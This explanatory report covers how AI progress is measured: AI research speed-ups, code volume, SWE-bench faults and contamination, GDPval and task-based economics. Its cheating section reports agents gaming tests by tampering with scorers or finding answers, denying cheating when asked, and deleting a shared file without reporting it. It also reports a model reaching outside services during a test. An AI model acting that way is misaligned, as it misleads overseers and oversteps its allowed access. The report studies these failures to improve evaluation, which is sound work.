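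Some of the report's other evidence comes closer to measuring results. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people asked these questions instead. This suggests that agents were solving problems that people used to bring to colleagues, which running time alone couldn't show.

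OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts the measures into inputs, process and outputs. It counts agent use as an input, which seems right. An hour of agent use achieves much more on some tasks than on others. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing inference and serving code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). More questionably, the follow-up lists lines of code as an output, alongside OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

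### Lines of code

Programmers distrusted line counts long before AI, because the same feature can take 50 lines or 500, and a good repair may delete more code than it adds. Still, people rarely wrote thousands of lines for no reason when writing them was slow, a limit that agents have removed.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure was over 45 times in the third quarter, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

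Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When it polled 130 employees from its research teams in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. If code volume tracked productivity, the jump from 8 to 45 would mean engineers became more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next. It seems more likely that agents wrote a lot of code that nobody would have written before, or that the two figures count code differently.

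Some of that extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fall in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but the number of fixes is not, because it would be the same if none of them had worked.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested whether more code leads to more finished software, using records from about 700 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet done so. Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests, which are batches of code that a programmer submits for review, by 23%. There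 was no statistically significant increase in the number of issues and larger projects that firms completed, and the study could rule out an increase above 12%.

Code review was the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and they sent back a larger share of the code. Chen and Stratton also estimated how long the completed issues would take an engineer and found no change, which suggests that the issues had not become bigger. The study is good evidence that the amount of code can grow without a matching increase in finished software. Its 30% figure probably understates what current agents do, though, because the data end in March 2026 and cover whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools.

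### Why 45 times the code can mean twice the progress

METR tried to measure the effect on Anthropic's research more directly. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The report's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

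The published part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

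METR's figure compares speeds. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 index points a year, they would now gain about 19. Anthropic's figure of 45 compares amounts of code. The speed calculation doesn't measure how much code the engineers wrote, and code is only one of the things research needs.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has estimated how much faster the researchers themselves would have to work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both larger training runs and better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and computation for experiments, which Cotra treats as equally important:

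$$\text{rate of discovery} = \text{labour}^{1/2} \times \text{experiment compute}^{1/2}$$

With the same computation, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed requires nine times the labour and doubling it requires four times. Cotra raises the final estimate to about 10 because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

On this argument, a twofold speed-up in progress, a tenfold speed-up in labour and a 45-fold increase in code could all be true at once. But the tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal exponents. If labour had an exponent of 0.7, tripling the rate of discovery would take about 5 times the labour, and at 0.3 it would take about 39 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which fits the estimate, but self-reports of productivity are weak evidence.

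METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

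The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's conclusion, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, but the index's uncertain units are another weakness, so the factor of two is a rough estimate.

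### When a large amount of activity pays off

Activity on a huge scale sometimes produces a major result. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, the number of hours in 440 years of full-time human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Either way, the agents' hours led to a correct proof.

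It helped that a computer could check the proof. A proof checker is a program that verifies that each step follows from the ones before, so people don't have to read thousands of failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 make it almost certain. Real agents can share partial results, which this calculation ignores. But without an automatic way to check answers, somebody would have to find about ten correct ones among 10,000.

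Experiments support this. METR cites results for AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, which solved close to 0% of problems in one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. It also cites *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. Where no program could check the answers, the researchers had to choose one by majority vote or with a model that grades answers, and the results levelled off after several hundred attempts. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study had a similar difficulty, because people had to review the extra code.

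Making a program run faster is another task that suits many attempts, because a computer can time each result and check that the program still works. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

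An automatic score can still miss part of what people want. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computation. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which nobody would have discovered by having them make more attempts at the same score.

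## What does a passed benchmark task show?

A benchmark score counts the tasks a model passed, so its meaning depends on what each pass shows. Coding benchmarks are the best ones for studying this because their tasks come from real software projects, a computer can check the answers, and researchers have reviewed the passes by hand.

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, dates from 2023. Its tasks are problems that people had reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects written in Python. One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's check on new usernames accepted a name with an invisible line break at the end. The fix changed one symbol in each of the two patterns that describe a valid name.

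### From the issue to the score

An agent that attempts this task receives the issue (the written report of the problem) and a copy of the project from before the fix. It looks for the relevant file, edits it and submits the change. A program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and pass only if the change fixes the problem. Others already pass on the old code and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

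A pass doesn't show that the agent could notice a bug, describe it or decide that it is worth fixing, because somebody did all of that before the agent started. It also doesn't show that the agent worked out the fix by reasoning about the code, since it may have seen the fix in training or found it online. The tests cover only the behaviour that their author thought to test, and they don't check whether other programmers will be able to read the code. The final count gives Django's two changed lines the same weight as a much harder repair. A single pass also doesn't show that the agent would pass on a second attempt.

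### What human reviewers found

In August 2025, METR compared the results of automatic tests with a full human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's work passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then examined 15 submissions in detail, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work.

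| Defect | Among 4 submissions that passed the tests | Among 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working main function and little else. The percentages are rough because, with four submissions, each one counts for 25%. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the average time needed to do a task from scratch. So the agent may have done most of the work on these issues, even though it finished none of them.

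A larger study followed in March 2026. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 submissions by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR counted any submission that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted 68% of those. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its submissions accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the submissions that had passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below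 the test score.

Some rejected submissions were just untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the issue. METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been the most common defect in the 2025 comparison. But the review was also harsh because each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and a chance to respond. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing code that could be merged. There was also some sign that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but it mostly disappeared when METR looked only at the leading model of each period.

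Strong evidence shows that about half of the passing solutions from 2024 and 2025 models weren't mergeable. That share may be lower for current models.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

The submissions in the maintainers' study came from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. In the original, some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague, and some tests could fail because of the operating system. Three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of these had faults, partly because the projects' maintainers had merged the original fixes.

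Developers soon began routinely reporting SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced new models. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%).

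In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the issue. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the issue. In one example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

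The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which a strong model had kept failing. Such tasks are the most likely to have faults. If all the others were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which the model couldn't have worked out from the issue.

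OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task, over up to 15 turns. All three could recall at least some of the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's identification number.

The 31 near-impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of any model's score came from memorization, and a model that had memorized a fix might have found it anyway. But it was no longer clear what a gain of a few points meant. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

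Verified was also close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score so near the top that a benchmark no longer separates them. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from the coding-agent company Cognition, includes an example from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 88.3% and GPT-6 Astra 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but they scored 21.5% and 57.9% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4. The older tasks were too easy to reveal a large difference between the two models.

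### Passing by cheating

An agent can also pass without doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. An agent might look up a published solution, read a file that contains the answer, or tamper with the scoring program. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 comparison because the agent had found the developers' fix on the code-sharing site GitHub.

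In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run to measure how much cheating can inflate a score. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Telling the models that cheating meant automatic failure, and listing what counted as cheating, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

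The UK AI Security Institute found lower rates of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute examined cheated, however, and that most did not admit it when asked. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The institute's staff read through the runs before publishing capability results, so that cheating doesn't count as success. This takes a lot of work, and Efroni warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. Efroni's alternative is to plant shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

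In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A check on free space would have counted the run as a success.

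| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be noise.

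Subtracting these rates from the same models' benchmark scores would be a mistake, because how often models cheat depends heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of the agents cheated when they had no teammates' work to look at, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

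The wording of a task also affects how a model does it. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability at chess, and it used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as relying on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. Some measured cheating probably comes from unclear rules, though this argument doesn't apply to an agent that tampers with its own scorer.

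### Grading what a maintainer would merge

Work that maintainers would reject can still pass tests, so one remedy is to score it against the maintainers' standards too. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition built this way. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The instructions are short, and the agent has to work out much of what the maintainer wants from the existing code, as a new contributor would. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in Verified.

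The maintainer divides the requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points of quality, and gives them weights. A submission's score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{weight of the requirements it meets}}{\text{total weight}} & \text{if it meets every blocker} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the blockers carry 70 of 100 points. A submission that meets all of them and earns half of the remaining points scores 85%, while one that misses a single blocker scores zero, even if it meets every other requirement.

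Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The grading program also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. Other checks confirm that the agent hasn't changed unrelated files. A language model grades qualities such as readability. A language model can also adapt the tests when the agent makes a reasonable choice that they don't allow for. That should prevent the `get_annotation` problem, in which a correct fix fails because of a name.

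The blockers can be demanding. In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of those warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the submission fails, though many programmers would merge it and fix the detail later. This standard is closer to real review than a set of tests is, but it partly reflects one maintainer's taste.

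Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one place, the agent should fix it and also find and fix the same bug in similar code.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
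|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. These figures don't measure the share of submissions that a maintainer would merge. A submission that meets every blocker can still lose points for quality, so the share of submissions that meet every blocker is at least as high as the score and probably higher.

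Cognition sells coding agents, which gives it an interest in the results. But its own model, SWE-2, lost more than half its score in the new version, so the benchmark doesn't seem biased toward the company's product. A bigger limitation is that maintainers don't read the submissions. They have to anticipate their objections when they write the task, and the agent still gets no comments to respond to.

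### Scores that are too low

The faults in SWE-bench Verified also made good models look worse than they were. If 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer scores 83.6%. A model that solves 90% of the 418 sound tasks scores about 75%, and one that solves 99% scores about 83%. That looks like modest progress, but the first model fails 42 sound tasks and the second only 4. The faulty tasks were much of the reason scores leveled off at around 80% in early 2026, but somebody who saw this could easily have concluded that AI had stopped getting better at programming.

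METR's maintainers looked for the same problem by reviewing submissions that had failed the tests on 27 issues. They would have accepted a rejected fix on only one of those issues. The most likely explanation is that the studies looked at different failures. METR's study included older models, which fail many sound tasks, while OpenAI selected tasks that a stronger model had repeatedly failed. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so faulty tasks make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

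OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Many had tests that were too strict, but human reviewers also found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. Strict tests lower the score and weak tests raise it, so the errors partly cancel out, and we can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

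A poor scaffold can also lower a score. METR used a basic one in its 2025 comparison, and thought that better tools, more computation or examples of good work from the same project might have produced substantially better results. Errors in the test environment can also cause failures. In one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error made the task impossible to complete properly. The model kept looking for a way to complete it, and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert. A simple count of passes would have recorded this as a failure of ability.

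## Does doing most of a job's tasks amount to doing the job?

Coding is only a small part of the work people do. To study work more broadly, researchers divide jobs into tasks and count how many AI can do. Many studies of the United States take their tasks from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists 18,797 tasks across 923 occupations, or about 20 per occupation. Lawyers have 22, including drafting contracts, advising clients, predicting how cases will turn out, presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants.

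Researchers then judge which tasks AI could do and combine the judgements into a score for each occupation, as *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes. In its simplest form, an occupation's "exposure" to AI is

$$\text{exposure} = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if AI can do task $i$ and 0 if it can't, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If AI could do 18 of a lawyer's 22 tasks and all the tasks had equal weight, the exposure would be 82%. It would be 82% whichever four tasks were left, although a trial lawyer who can't present evidence is in more trouble than one who can't supervise assistants.

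The task lists also have gaps. A Stanford working paper from October 2026 compared O\*NET with workers' own accounts of their work. In six occupations, the workers described 79 tasks that O\*NET lacks, and their accounts matched only 75% of the tasks it lists, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026).

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Willison (2025) quotes, asks whether you could split your own job into well-defined tasks so that automating them all would automate the job. He suspects that most people would say no, and that the idea seems plausible for other people's jobs because we know less about them.

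### OpenAI's GDPval

An exposure score usually rests on somebody's opinion of what AI could do, whereas OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has models do the work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

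Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's deliverable with the human one, both unlabelled. A comparison took over an hour, so OpenAI used this method on 220 of the tasks.

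The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Mercor, a company that sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, has run newer models on 213 of the public tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports a top score of 88.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, with four other models close to 87%. Mercor ran the test itself, so its figures may not be strictly comparable with OpenAI's. On an extended version with 132 new tasks, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 76.4%, and Opus 5.5 scores 75.8%. These scores may be lower because the new tasks are harder, or because developers have tuned their models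 to tasks like the public ones.

A high GDPval score is good evidence that a model can turn a clear request into a professional document, but the benchmark leaves out much of the work that comes before and after. The prompt contains all the context, the model gets one attempt with no client feedback, and no task requires talking to anyone or using a company's own software.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much context matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length. The short versions left out details such as where in the files to find certain data. GPT-5 did worse on them, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

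Newer models are probably better at finding the relevant information. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares GDPval with APEX-Agents, a Mercor benchmark of banking, consulting and corporate law tasks that take a person about two hours. Unlike GDPval, which supplies only the necessary information, APEX-Agents supplies far more, so the agent has to find what matters. The best model now scores 84.2% on APEX-Agents.

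It is easier for an agent to find information that is somewhere in the files than to notice a problem nobody has mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from another data company, describes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break worth up to $250,000. It didn't tell her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters a great deal if the sale is delayed. The example shows that a correct answer can be incomplete advice, though one case can't establish how often agents miss such things.

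Somebody also has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time a professional would need to try a model once, review the result and redo the task if it wasn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

If a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task when that work isn't good enough, the expected time per task is $M + R + (1 - w)H$, where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the review time, $H$ is the time the professional needs to do the task alone, and $w$ is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough to keep. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, who needed 404 minutes. But review took 109 minutes and $w$ was 39%, so the total was about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as a professional working alone.

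A model that won every comparison would raise that to about 3.6, and almost all the remaining time would then be review. The calculation is harsh in assuming that the professional starts from nothing after a poor result and that nobody reviews human work. When other graders looked at the losing deliverables, they most often rated GPT-5's work "acceptable but subpar". On the other hand, they rated about 3% of the losing deliverables catastrophic, and the formula doesn't include the damage a catastrophic mistake could do.

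### How much work the benchmarks cover

GDPval samples 44 of 923 occupations. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined how much of the economy the better benchmarks cover together. It started with 29 benchmarks that test realistic work and that the best models hadn't yet saturated. A language model matched their prompts to O\*NET tasks, and a task counted as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

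By this rule the benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. These tasks belong to 208 occupations, which average only four or five covered tasks each. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 |
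| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

The benchmarks cover no occupations in six of the 22 job families. Much of the missing work is presumably physical or face to face, but some is office work that AI might well be able to do. For example, the benchmarks cover many of the tasks that lawyers do, but almost none of the tasks that legal secretaries and court clerks do, though their jobs are similarly exposed to AI. Smaller, middle-income office jobs seem to have the fewest tests for their level of exposure.

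Coverage only means that a test exists. A model could be excellent or useless at the other 95% of tasks, and we couldn't tell which from these benchmarks. Mercor also warns that its estimates are provisional and probably too low, because its list of benchmarks is incomplete. It limited the number of benchmarks from each job family, so the estimates leave out some of the coverage of programming. It also excluded saturated benchmarks, so the estimates may leave out tasks that AI already does well.

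Mercor has a commercial interest in the result, because it could build benchmarks for the work it identifies as untested. Its customers include the top five AI labs, according to Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI*, and Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announces that Mercor will also sell evaluation to ordinary companies. Still, *AI Agents for Human Work*, from the research project whose matching method Mercor borrowed, reports a similar imbalance, with agent benchmarks focused on programming while 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere.

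### The arithmetic of combination

Even in well-tested occupations, AI's good results on tasks don't seem to have changed the economy much. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got everything right in 20 attempts, each taking ten minutes or less. Yet Barton notes that AI seems to be adding only slightly, if at all, to US productivity growth.

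Slow adoption probably explains part of the gap. The simplification matters too, since the best score on the full accounting benchmark is 71.5%. But some of the gap would remain even if every office had perfect tools, because of how tasks combine.

Suppose AI takes over a share $p$ of the time a job requires and does that part $s$ times as fast, while the rest of the job stays the same. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

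$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a fraction $p$ of the time a job takes is automated, the job can be done at most $1/(1-p)$ times as fast, even if the automated part takes no time. Automating half of a ten-hour job makes it at most twice as fast, because five hours remain. Automating 90% makes it at most ten times as fast. If someone must then spend an hour checking the machine's work, two hours remain and the limit falls from ten times to five.

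The share $p$ is a share of time, which a count of tasks doesn't measure. If one of a job's ten tasks takes half the day, automating the other nine at most doubles the speed. The formula also gives a reason not to dismiss AI for having had small effects so far. In a job that takes ten hours, going from 0% to 90% automation saves nine hours. Going from 90% to 99% saves less than one more hour, but it raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold.

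Quality combines in a similar way. If a job consists of ten linked tasks, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Each task would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time for the whole job to succeed 95% of the time. A reviewer who caught and fixed half of the errors would raise the job's success rate from 60% to about 78%. Failures may also cluster. If the same difficult 5% of cases went wrong at every step, the other 95% would have no errors. The accountants' results show that people make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with a chain of human workers.

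### The O-ring model

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model of linked tasks, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) explains that in this model, the failure of any one step makes the whole process fail. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas points out that nobody wants a cook who follows only most of the steps of a recipe, and thinks many jobs work the same way.

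*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the others.

A made-up example shows the main results. Say a report is worth \$1,000 times the quality of its research times the quality of its writing, each scored from 0 to 1. A worker who spends half the day on each reaches 0.5 for both, so the report is worth \$250. For each task, the firm can buy a tool that raises the quality to 1. The first tool adds \$250, and the second adds another \$500. At \$300 each, neither tool is worth buying alone, but the pair adds \$750 for \$600. If the price fell gradually, the firm would buy nothing until the tools cost \$375 each, and would then buy both.

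This is why Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to adopt automation in bundles even if the technology improves smoothly. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports research that found AI improving steadily across a broad range of workplace tasks, and concludes that companies and workers have time to prepare. In the O-ring model, that steady improvement could still lead to sudden changes in what firms do.

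Now suppose the firm has no tools, but a machine can do the research at a quality of 0.5, no better than the worker. The worker can then spend the whole day writing, which raises the quality of the writing to 1 and doubles the report's value to \$500. If the machine's research improves to 0.9, the report is worth \$900, though it would still be worthless without the writing. The worker now does fewer tasks but contributes to a much more valuable product, so wages may rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other like this, the usual exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

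The gain can disappear once a machine can do the last task. If another machine could write at a quality of 0.9, the firm could produce a report worth \$810 without any workers, and the worker would add only \$90. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* says more cautiously that the effect on wages becomes less predictable when full automation is credible.

The number of writers a firm needs also depends on how many reports its customers want. If each writer produces work worth twice as much and customers don't buy more, the firm may keep half the writers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that employers named AI in about a fifth of the job cuts announced in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, more than any other reason. Employers' stated reasons are weak evidence of the cause, since "AI" may sound better to investors than falling sales. But they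 are enough reason to be wary of assuming that the workers who remain, or those who leave, will be better off.

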